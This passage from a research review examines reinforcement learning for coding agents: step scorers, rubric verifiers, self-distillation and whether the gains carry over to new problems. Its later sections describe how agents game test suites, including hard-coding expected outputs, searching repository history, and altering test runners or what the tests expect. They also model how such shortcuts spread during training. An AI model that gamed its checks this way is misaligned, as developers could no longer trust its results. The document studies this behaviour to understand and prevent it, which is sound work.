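A model can also learn to score steps. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) used rules to label about 15,000 agent actions, giving credit for opening relevant files, editing the right file, passing tests and not repeating earlier actions. They trained a scorer on these labels and used it to choose among an agent's candidate actions, without training the agent. On 100 tasks with GPT-5 mini, the average number of steps fell from 15.2 to 12.2, but the number of tasks solved also fell, from 57 to 51, which could be chance. The scorer's reliability is doubtful in any case, because its average score was nearly the same on solved tasks (0.489) as on unsolved ones (0.482). *When Agents go Astray* likewise uses a step scorer to correct an agent while it works, without changing the agent's weights.

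SWE-TRACE uses its scores in training. Cui and colleagues and Li, Wang and colleagues both reproduced it and found that it beat GRPO by two to three points on SWE-bench Verified, though each team's own method scored higher. Combining SWE-TRACE with counterfactual replay raised the 14-billion-parameter model to 44.9%, higher than either method achieved alone.

A rubric is likely to be more precise if its writer has read the code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and then writes a checklist, giving each item a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 judges whether the patch meets each item without running the code. The patch's score is the total weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all items. For the 40-step repair, the items might be averaging the two middle elements (3),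 handling an empty list (2) and leaving shared code alone (2). The agent's patch meets only the first, so it scores 3/7, or 0.43, while the test suite gives it 0.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the checklist scores to choose one of 16 patches that Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote for each SWE-bench Verified task. The chosen patches solved 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 39.6% for random choice, 49.0% for choice based on agent-written tests, and 65.6% for perfect choice. The checklists would have a weakness as a training reward, since GPT-5 judged only 54% of their objections useful when a patch passed the real tests but scored low. Many of the other objections demanded one particular fix or repeated another item. The main results cover choosing among finished patches and do not test training or the scoring of single steps.

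*SWE-RM* makes the case for learned scorers in training as well, because tests cannot rank two attempts that both pass or both fail.

### Step scores against distillation from a hint

Li, Su and colleagues collected build failures that come without tests. A patch that compiles may still be wrong, for example because the agent deleted the failing lines. The reward is therefore 0 if the code does not compile, 0.5 if it only compiles, and 1 if it compiles and another model, Kimi K2.5, judges the patch equivalent to the developer's repair. The agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, had up to 50 steps per attempt and eight attempts per task. The researchers trained it on 1,110 of the tasks and used the other 400 for evaluation.

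For attempts that compile, Kimi K2.5 also gives each tool call a score s from 0 to 1. The scores leave the reward alone and only redistribute the update within an attempt. When the attempt's advantage is positive, step i gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_i}{\bar{s}}$$

where s̄ is the attempt's average score, weighted by the length of each step. Three equally long steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. When the advantage is negative, the order reverses, and the worst step gets the strongest push down.

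The alternative was distillation from a privileged prompt. The teacher was the same model given a hint of about 180 words, derived from the developer's repair, on how to reason towards the fix. In OPSD, the agent works without the hint and the teacher scores its tokens, much as in SDPO. In π-Distill, the teacher attempts the task with the hint, and the model without the hint learns from those attempts. Both versions kept the layered reward and started from a checkpoint already trained with it.

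| Training | Correct repairs (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | – |
| Layered reward | 48.0 | 23.5 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 47.5 | – |
| Layered reward and step scores | 53.0 | 17.0 |
| Layered reward and OPSD | about 36 | about 23 |
| Layered reward and π-Distill | about 35 | about 12 |

With step scores, the agent repaired 20 more of the 400 programs and used over 25% fewer steps. A paired test gives p ≈ 0.006, though this does not account for variation between training runs. Kimi K2.5 judged both the repairs and the steps, but human reviewers agreed with its verdict on 90% of 400 audited patches. The layered and all-or-nothing rewards differed by half a percentage point, or two programs, which is too small a difference to favour either.

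Both kinds of distillation left the model slightly worse than before any training. Li, Su and colleagues attribute this to dilution. A repair depends on a few decisions, such as what to edit and when to stop, but most of the agent's tokens are formatting, file paths and explanation. The distillation penalty adds up the distance from the teacher over all of them:

$$R' = R - \beta\sum_t \text{KL}_t$$

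If the distance averages 0.01 per token and β is 0.02, the value used for OPSD, the penalty is 0.2 for a 1,000-token attempt and 2 for a 10,000-token attempt. A correct 10,000-token repair would then score −1, lower than a failed 1,000-token attempt at −0.2. A similar effect may help explain why π-Distill's attempts shrank to about 950 tokens and often ended before the repair was complete. Under OPSD, the agent instead became almost deterministic, and its edits succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 81% under the layered reward alone.

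The paper concludes that token-level distillation cannot replace outcome rewards and step credit in long tool-use tasks. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it sums the penalty into one number per attempt, so the update, unlike SDPO's, no longer distinguishes the tokens on which teacher and agent disagreed. The paper's only run that put the penalty into the token advantages used a coefficient of 1 and soon diverged. Dilution could still affect SDPO on long attempts, and inserting a hint at the step that went wrong, as Cursor does, is one way to limit it.

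### Large training runs still score the end result

SWE-MILE, counterfactual replay, SWE-TRACE and the step scores for build failures all have training results on repository tasks, with models of 9 to 35 billion parameters. The language-server reward is still a proposal.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent large effort that does not use step rewards. A team led by Xiaomi built 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases in 23 languages. For each task, an agent removes a working feature from a codebase, describes what the feature should do, and writes hidden tests by running the original code. The tests must fail in two runs without the feature and pass in four runs with it. The team kept only tasks that a strong model solved some of the time, but not always, which should reduce the number of groups that produce no update.

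The team then trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO and a binary reward, using 32 attempts per task and up to 500 turns per attempt. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of issue repair, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

The agent also changed how it worked, although no reward depended on its intermediate steps. During training, the average number of searches and file reads before the first edit rose from 27 to 40, and the number of different checks after the last edit rose from 2.0 to 2.5. An agent can therefore learn useful habits in long tasks from a pass-fail reward, given enough attempts. The reward may also make attempts longer. On SWE-bench Pro they grew from 37 turns to 50, much as they did under GRPO in Cui and colleagues' experiments. But on ProgramBench, where the agent builds whole programs, they shrank from 155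 turns to 123.

Ye and colleagues tested how the quality of the tasks and their verifiers affected training. Training on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned and checked led to a DeepSWE score 4.6 points lower than training on the 5,545 that had. They did not test whether step credit would have helped.

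## Whether the gains carry over to new problems

CodeMidas training improved a model's scores on benchmarks it had not trained on. SDPO's main coding result comes from a weaker test, because Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) noted this overlap in March, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. In October, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing, and SDPO no longer improved the scores.

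### Four kinds of generalization

A trained model can face something new in at least four ways. The examples assume that it practised on the median task.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The tests | the median of lists that no training test used |
| The problem | a function for the 25th percentile |
| The domain | a physics question |
| The lack of feedback | one attempt at a function, with no test report to read |

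A model can do well on new tests of the same problem and still fail on a new problem. Suppose training teaches it to add the missing branch for even-length lists. The function is then correct, so it passes any further tests of the median. But the model may have learned only that a function called `median` needs this branch. When asked for the 25th percentile, it might return the element at position `len(ordered) // 4`, even if the percentile is defined so that it can fall between two elements. For [1,2,3,4], that gives 2 instead of 1.75, which repeats the original mistake.

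### SDPO with separate training and test problems

Adhinarta and colleagues split the 131 problems into two halves, trained on one half, and held back some of the tests for the training problems. They trained three models with SDPO and with GRPO for 200 steps, using four random seeds and otherwise following the original set-up. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after 80 steps, the length of the original comparison.

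| Model | Method | Training problems, same tests | Training problems, new tests | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SDPO | 48.6 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 43.8 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | SDPO | 49.2 | 43.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 45.4 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | SDPO | 52.9 | 48.5 | 25.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 39.7 | 36.2 | 32.7 |

For every model, SDPO led on the training problems, as in the original paper, but trailed on new ones. Scores changed by the following number of points between the start of training and step 200.

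| Model | SDPO, same tests | SDPO, new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO kept 76% to 91% of its gain when only the tests were new and none when the problems were new. Half of a problem's tests are usually enough to tell whether a program is correct, so holding back the other half is a weak test of what the model has learned.

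With the Qwen3 models, SDPO also lost its advantage on the training problems. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps, and at step 200 Qwen3-8B solved 50.9% with GRPO and 48.9% with SDPO. Olmo still did better on those problems with SDPO.

The evidence that SDPO failed to help on new problems is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Qwen3-14B lost a negligible half a point, but Olmo dropped almost 10 points, far more than the differences between seeds. GRPO gained only two or three problems out of about 65.

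The small training set encourages memorization, since a model would make almost 800 attempts at each problem over 200 steps. GRPO improved on new problems under the same conditions, so repetition alone can't explain SDPO's failure. But SDPO might do better with thousands of problems.

### Larger training sets

Kim and colleagues tested how the number of training problems affects results in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 problems, and gave the SDPO teacher full solutions. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's.

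On benchmarks with other problems, the model scored higher the more problems it had trained on with GRPO. SDPO lowered the model's score most when it trained on the fewest problems, and even training on the full set of 14,000 left the model below its starting score.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on code in *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*. They trained on the TACO collection and tested on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and newer LiveCodeBench problems. They used on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), with a teacher that read a reference solution rather than error output. After 100 steps, average pass@1 had risen from 44.4% to 45.5% for Qwen3-4B but fallen from 48.7% to 47.4% for Qwen3-8B.

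Wu and colleagues then used each trained model, without the reference solutions, to teach a fresh copy of the original. This second stage brought the averages to 46.5% and 48.8%. For the smaller model, most of the gain came from the easy problems in MBPP+, and its score on the newest LiveCodeBench problems did not change. In these results, performance on new code neither collapsed nor improved substantially.

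Stopping after 100 steps may have affected the results. In a longer run on mathematics, OPSD raised Qwen3-4B's average to 22.2% at step 140, but the score had fallen to 9.1% by step 200. The teacher's weights stayed fixed while the student changed, and the two models' predictions moved further apart.

### New questions and new domains

SDPO's gains carry over to new problems that closely resemble the training problems. Hübotter and colleagues used separate training and test questions for four science subjects and for tool use, where the model turns a request into a call to a program. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated these experiments, training Qwen3-8B for 200 steps, and also tested each trained model on the other four domains. The last two columns show the average change on those four domains.

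| Trained on | Same domain: SDPO | Same domain: GRPO | Other domains: SDPO | Other domains: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Within the training domain, both methods raised the average from about 50% to 66% or 67%. The 2,400 chemistry questions have more in common with one another than competition programming problems do. Kim and colleagues point out that the questions are of only six types, such as calculating a molecular weight. A new question may therefore need the same procedure as a training question, applied to a different molecule.

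SDPO's scores outside the training domain fell by 7 to 17 points after training on any science subject. After physics training, its tool-use score fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points between seeds. That spread is wide enough that some runs may have almost stopped producing valid tool calls. *Denser neq Better* finds that SDPO causes more forgetting than GRPO when a model trains on one task after another. It also describes a loop in which the teacher and student reinforce each other's formatting quirks.

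The original SDPO paper found slightly less forgetting than with GRPO, but this does not directly contradict these results, because it came from other kinds of task and only 80 steps of training. Related methods do not always cause losses outside the training domain. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on code with a method called OPSA raised its AIME24 mathematics score by 5.6 points.

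### Whether the updates point towards higher rewards

Adhinarta and colleagues also examined the updates before any training had taken place. In theory, a perfect teacher would give the same direction as a policy gradient. Let J be the average reward and let the teacher be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where R is the reward, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller β makes the teacher favour correct answers more strongly. With the teacher held fixed, the gradient of the distance to it is

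$$\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\log Z - \frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla J$$

The log Z term drops out because the average of ∇log π is zero. Reducing the distance therefore increases the reward.

To see how close the real teacher comes, they computed SDPO's update on the training problems and a GRPO gradient on the new ones. The cosine similarity between the two is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A small enough step along SDPO's update raises the reward on new problems only if the similarity is positive.

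| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +0.42 | +0.06 |

SDPO's updates were almost identical across seeds, while GRPO's varied widely. SDPO therefore provides a steady signal, as claimed, but that signal does little to improve performance on new problems.

These similarities do not predict training results very well. SDPO's similarity was highest on Olmo, where it also had its biggest loss on new problems, perhaps because the direction of the updates changed during the 200 steps. The comparison may also favour GRPO, because GRPO supplied the reference gradient.

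### Fewer different solutions

Qwen3-14B wrote fewer structurally different programs in eight attempts at a training problem after SDPO training than after GRPO training. Adhinarta and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorization. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) show in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* how self-distillation can make a policy's outputs less varied, even when the policy learns only from correct solutions.

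They study a teacher that reads a correct attempt sampled from the policy, as SDPO's teacher does when a sibling passes. Suppose the original policy writes correct program A k times as often as correct program B. At the optimum of their simplified objective, the ratio becomes

$$k\,\exp\left(\frac{\bar{i}_A - \bar{i}_B}{1+\beta}\right)$$

where ī is the average change in a program's log-probability when the teacher sees a correct attempt, and β is the weight of a penalty for leaving the original policy. With a pass-fail reward and the same kind of penalty, the ratio would stay at k, because both programs earn the same reward.

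For example, a policy might solve the median task with an `if` branch three times as often as with Python's `statistics.median`. Suppose that showing the teacher either version doubles its probability for that version and halves its probability for the other. The teacher is shown the branch version 75% of the time, so if β is 0, the ratio at the optimum rises from 3 to 6. If a new teacher then starts from this policy, the ratio at the next optimum is about 16. The library version has then fallen from 25% of solutions to about 6%, even though it is correct.

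Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on path-finding puzzles and science questions, not on code. On the puzzles, self-distillation gave good pass@1, but additional attempts solved few new problems. When they blocked some of the usual routes by removing connections, the self-distilled models failed completely. The equivalent in programming would be knowing how to do a task only with a library function, then having to work in a language without it.

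The choice of loss function also affects variety. In chemistry experiments, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that reverse KL compounds the decline in variety, because the less varied student then becomes the teacher. A different measure of distance between student and teacher can offset this.

### Imitating a teacher that has seen the answer

The teacher's extra information also gives the student a target that it cannot fully reach without that information. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, describe the problem with conditional mutual information:

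$$I(y_t; f \mid x, y_{<t}) > 0$$

Someone who has read the problem x and the answer so far could predict the teacher's next token y_t better if they also knew the feedback f.

Suppose the correct siblings for the median task are evenly split between the branch version and the library version. A teacher shown one version gives its opening token a probability of 0.9 and the other version's 0.1. The student doesn't know which sibling the teacher saw, so its best prediction is 0.5 for each. The gap between teacher and student is 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bits.

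If the sibling for this task is nearly always the library version, the student can almost close the gap by memorizing that median programs begin with an import. That improves the training loss but doesn't help with problems that no library function solves. This is called leakage of privileged information, because the student learns to reproduce what the teacher knew instead of how to work it out. According to Li, Shi and colleagues, useful corrections dominate early in training and leakage dominates later, which would explain why SDPO's scores can rise and then fall.

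Some of the teacher's influence on code also concerns superficial choices. *TISD* (2026) examined failed LiveCodeBench attempts and identified the token in each on which teacher and student disagreed most. For Qwen3-1.7B, this token typically accounted for about a fifth of the total disagreement. Often the disagreement at that token was only about variable names or comments.

DemoPSD tries to limit leakage by trusting the teacher less where it disagrees with the student. The new target is proportional to

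$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{student}}^{\,\alpha}$$

where α grows with the disagreement. This kept the policy more varied than SDPO did and improved scores on science questions, including a benchmark outside the training set.

On code, the same rule could weaken useful corrections. In the earlier median example, the student gave `if` a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gave it 0.50. With α at 0.5, the target is only 0.26. The disagreement is large because the student made a mistake, but the formula treats it like leakage.

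### Losing the habit of checking

A teacher model that is given the solution tends to express less doubt, and a student model trained to imitate it may stop checking its own work. Kim and colleagues gave a reasoning model 100 mathematics problems and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps". Without help, the model got 30% right and averaged 13,054 tokens and 182 uses of these words per answer. With the full solution in the prompt, it got 98% right and averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 uses.

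They then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers, one written without help and the other with the solution in view. Its AIME24 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the first set and to 20.2% after training on the second. Since every answer in both sets was correct, the larger drop came from how the model had reached its answers.

Kim and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO while directly penalizing the ten hesitation words, to test whether shorter answers were a cause of the lower scores or only a side effect. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under SDPO. This suggests that losing hesitation helped cause the lower scores, at least in mathematics.

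*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of damage in models that reason at length before answering. Self-distillation from full solutions lowered the average mathematics score of all five models trained, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The trained models did as well as the originals or better when limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, but worse when allowed more than 30,000. The original models benefited most from reconsidering their work at those longer lengths.

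Comparing teachers helps isolate the cause. Qwen3-1.7B's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher was also given the solution. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. In answers written by a thinking model, the full solution also more than halved the share of positions where the teacher assigned substantial probability to several continuations.

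None of these experiments trained on code. Robert and Qader, whose August 2026 review covers mathematics, consider the narrowing of reasoning paths the main failure of self-distillation, but note that other training methods can also cause it. A short error report may do less harm than a complete solution, because the teacher still has to work out the fix.

### What this implies for diagnostic feedback

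The failure on new coding problems is evidence against SDPO, but it does not show that error reports are useless for training. SDPO's teacher receives error output only when a group has no correct attempt, so as the model learns the training problems, the teacher receives fewer error reports and more correct attempts from the same group. Adhinarta and colleagues did not test the effects of error reports and correct attempts separately on new problems, so copying correct attempts could account for much of the overfitting.

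A useful control is to give the teacher irrelevant information. Adhinarta and colleagues did this for OPSD on mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer without its thinking mode, using a teacher with that mode either on or off. The table shows average scores on three competitions. The untrained model averaged 19.3%.

| Teacher reads | Thinking teacher | Non-thinking teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
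| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| A solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

The student improved by learning to think at length like the teacher, and the correct solution added nothing. Running the same control on SDPO, with error reports from unrelated programs, would show whether the model learns from the content of the reports. The false-report test of RLEF doesn't answer this question, because it measured how a trained model used the reports rather than what they had contributed to its training.

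Other ways of using diagnostic feedback have improved results on new problems. RESD improved results on held-out Manufactoria problems, although these all used the same small language. RefineRL raised first-attempt scores on LiveCodeBench. RLEF's gains carried over to two other benchmarks, but its effect on first attempts was uncertain, so a model trained this way may do better on new problems only when it has public tests to run.

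## How agents learn to game a test suite

Almost every coding score so far counts a program as correct if it passes the tests. If the tests for the median task used only odd-length lists, the function with the even-length bug would pass and receive the full reward, and training would make the model more likely to write it. That would be an ordinary bug that the tests missed. A model can also get the reward without doing the intended task, for example by copying the expected outputs into its program. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the verifier. A reward based only on the tests reinforces both missed bugs and reward hacking.

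### Why a test suite accepts wrong programs

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, calls both cases silent false positives. Let A(c) be 1 if the verifier accepts program c, and let T(c) be 1 if the program really does the task. A silent false positive is then a program with

$$A(c) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(c) = 0$$

Sometimes the tests miss a case. In other environments the agent can look up the answer, perhaps in the project's later history or in a readable file of expected outputs. The agent may also have permission to change the tests or the program that scores them.

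Test suites often miss cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who proposed the language-server reward) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified and a similar collection, R2E-Gym. The tests accepted at least one wrong solution on 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks.

Small errors in the verifier can matter as much as missing tests. Ray wrote a toy code verifier with deliberate bugs, one of which let a program pass if it printed the expected answer, even if its function returned something else. The verifier accepted 55.7% of Ray's wrong programs. When Ray fixed the verifier step by step, requiring the right return value cut the number accepted from 55 in 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. Ray designed the wrong programs to exploit these bugs, so the figures aren't estimates of how often ordinary verifiers fail.

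Stricter tests can reject valid solutions. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that the reviewers who helped produce SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% of the tasks they sampled because the tests might do this. Protecting the scoring program carries less of this risk. The paper's own benchmark rebuilds each program from its source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score.

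### What the shortcuts look like

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a simple shortcut that *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026) found in inductive reasoning tasks, where models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained on pass-fail rewards often listed each example's label instead, which passed because the verifier checked only those examples. The Lua models did much the same thing when they hard-coded the answers to public tests.

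Agents working in repositories have more ways to game tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, treats gaming as a false positive that the agent seeks out by exploiting leaked information or weak checks. The team reviewed the training attempts of an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, for possible gaming. It had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and cut off network access where the task didn't need it.

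| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Passed the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 60.0 |
| Fits the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searches the repository's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Writes the patch around the evaluator | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Alters the program that runs the tests | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looks up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieves a solution or part of one | 4.3 | 72.3 |
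| Alters what the tests expect | 3.7 | 47.3 |

Only retrieving a solution was associated with a clearly higher pass rate. The other behaviours may still inflate pass rates, because the comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty and agents may turn to them mostly on hard tasks, where they would otherwise have passed even less often.

### A simple model of the rate

How fast a shortcut spreads depends on how common it is at the start and how much reward it earns. As an illustration, suppose that a model chooses among a fixed set of strategies and trains by natural policy gradient. This variant of the policy gradient measures the size of an update by the change in the model's probabilities instead of the change in its weights. With exact gradients, the probability of strategy y then follows

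$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y) = r(y) - V$$

where r(y) is the strategy's average reward and V is the average over all attempts. Subtracting the equation for honest solutions (g) from the one for shortcuts (h) removes V:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(g)} = r(h) - r(g)$$

Suppose that 1% of attempts are shortcuts, 2% are correct solutions and 97% fail. If shortcuts and correct solutions both receive a reward of 1, both become more common as failures become rarer, and their ratio stays at one to two. Once nearly every attempt passes, the average reward is close to 1, but a third of the passes are shortcuts.

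Hidden tests that catch 80% of shortcuts make the ratio fall, but how far depends on which shortcuts they catch.

| Hidden tests | Shortcuts among final passes |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Always catch the same four-fifths of shortcuts | 9% |
| Catch any shortcut four times in five | close to 0% |

A fixed suite behaves like the second row, because a program that passes it once will normally pass it every time. The surviving shortcuts start at 0.2% of attempts, or one for every ten correct solutions, and that ratio stays the same. A suite that draws new tests for each attempt comes closer to the third row, where every shortcut earns an average reward of only 0.2.

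The model also suggests why agents are more likely to game hard tasks. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and a shortcut always passes. The log ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts then grows at the rate 1 − p. If shortcuts start at 1% of attempts and p stays fixed, they take nine times as long to reach half of all attempts when p is 0.9 as when p is 0.1. Training normally raises p as well, so the outcome depends on how quickly the agent learns the task compared with the shortcut.

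### Why equal rewards may not keep the ratio equal

Ordinary policy gradients don't preserve the ratio even in this simple setting. The rule that Shang and colleagues studied favours the more common of two equally rewarded strategies. With the same starting shares and one strategy of each kind, shortcuts would make up 14% of passes when half of all attempts pass, and about 2% when 99% pass. If the starting shares were reversed, shortcuts would make up about 98% of passes at that later point.

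Moya and colleagues derive the general equation for exact gradients and a pass-fail reward. Let p now be the share of attempts that pass, q the share of passes that are wrong, and z the log ratio of wrong passes to correct ones. Then

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

where s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in the space of weights that most increase the log-probability of wrong passes, correct programs and rejected programs. The second term in the bracket is never negative and grows as wrong passes become more common. The first can have either sign. It is positive if the change that favours correct programs over rejected ones favours wrong passes even more.

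With one strategy of each kind and no shared features, the bracket reduces to 2q − 1, so wrong passes increase their share of all passes only if they already make up more than half. Real programs share features, which can change this result. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, wrong passes began at 30% of all passes and their share still grew. Correctness improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising.

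They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the others. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

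The simple model would have predicted about half. Practice at copying probably transferred more easily between prompts, because copying works the same way on every prompt, while a correct answer has to apply the rules. The task is artificial, but it shows how far a shared model can drift from the starting ratio.

### Measuring the pressure during real training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) also examines why some traits of a model become more common, and which training pressures cause this, but in real training runs. Published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, it introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring those pressures, which the team tested on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

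The rate model above is much narrower. It fixes the list of strategies in advance and treats the difference in reward as the only influence on which one the agent uses. It can't account for a new shortcut that the agent invents halfway through training, and someone has to label each attempt as honest or not.

A related result extends the rate model from strategies to any trait z that an attempt may have to some degree. If each output's trait score stays fixed, the average changes under natural policy gradient at the rate

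$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \text{Cov}(z, r)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and the reward, so a trait can spread without itself increasing the reward. If successful shortcuts usually began with a long comment, long comments would become more common along with the shortcuts.

This is the selection part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model during 20 steps of GRPO on school mathematics, not code. When each feature's definition was held fixed, the equation accurately accounted for changes in the features' average levels. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether its level would rise or fall, but the size and timing of the change varied between features. Measuring this correlation early could warn of a shortcut if someone knows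 which feature to track.

### Honest mistakes that the tests reward

Zhang measured how ordinary gaps in a test suite affect training, and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 tasks from MBPP. The reward came from the original tests in one arm, about three per task, and from about 105 automatically generated tests per task in the other. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with matching seeds and settings.

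The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out problems the model trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of the one trained on the weak tests. The 90% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.42 to +0.74, so any average harm from the weak tests over these 400 steps was small.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 attempts that earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. After weighting, 47.57% were verifiably wrong, meaning that the weak tests had rewarded a real bug. The other attempts included some whose failures were artifacts of the suites themselves. In two other model families, the verifiably wrong share was 45.37% and 62.78%.

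The false positives didn't become more common during training. They were already at their long-run level in the first steps, and the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. The simple rate model predicts roughly this pattern when correct and incorrect programs earn the same reward. The attempts also showed no signs of deliberate gaming. All 55 wrong programs in the largest group Zhang examined were different, whereas a learned trick would probably have produced many similar ones.

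Zhang could predict which tasks would produce false positives by sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed only the weak tests. The rank correlation between this count and the number of false positives later rewarded in training was 0.80. This check takes little compute, and developers could use it to find tasks that need more tests.

The experiment used small models, short tasks and 400 steps, and the models had no way to alter the tests, so it gives little reassurance about an agent that can explore a repository for hours.

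### A few bad examples before reinforcement learning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a chance to tamper with a test. The task is an arithmetic puzzle rather than ordinary programming. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. A separate check, which training never uses, records whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

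Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning them first. Two learned to game the test, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers often do, but o4-mini occasionally passed by cheating when it couldn't find an answer. As a result, about 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, showed successful cheating.

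After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never gamed the test. During the reinforcement learning that followed, some learned to do so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached gaming rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%, so the effect of the bad examples varied by model.

The rate model explains part of this. A strategy that the agent never tries can't earn a reward, so its share stays at zero. Once fine-tuning has made the shortcut possible, the shortcut has an advantage on every puzzle that the agent can't reliably solve. The rate model also implies that more bad examples should make the shortcut take over sooner without changing its final share.

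Khalifa and colleagues tested this with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed gaming. Llama-3.2-3B's gaming rate ended near 80% in all three cases and got there sooner with more gaming examples, as the rate model predicts. Qwen2.5-3B didn't fit the prediction, because its gaming rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples showed gaming and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% did.

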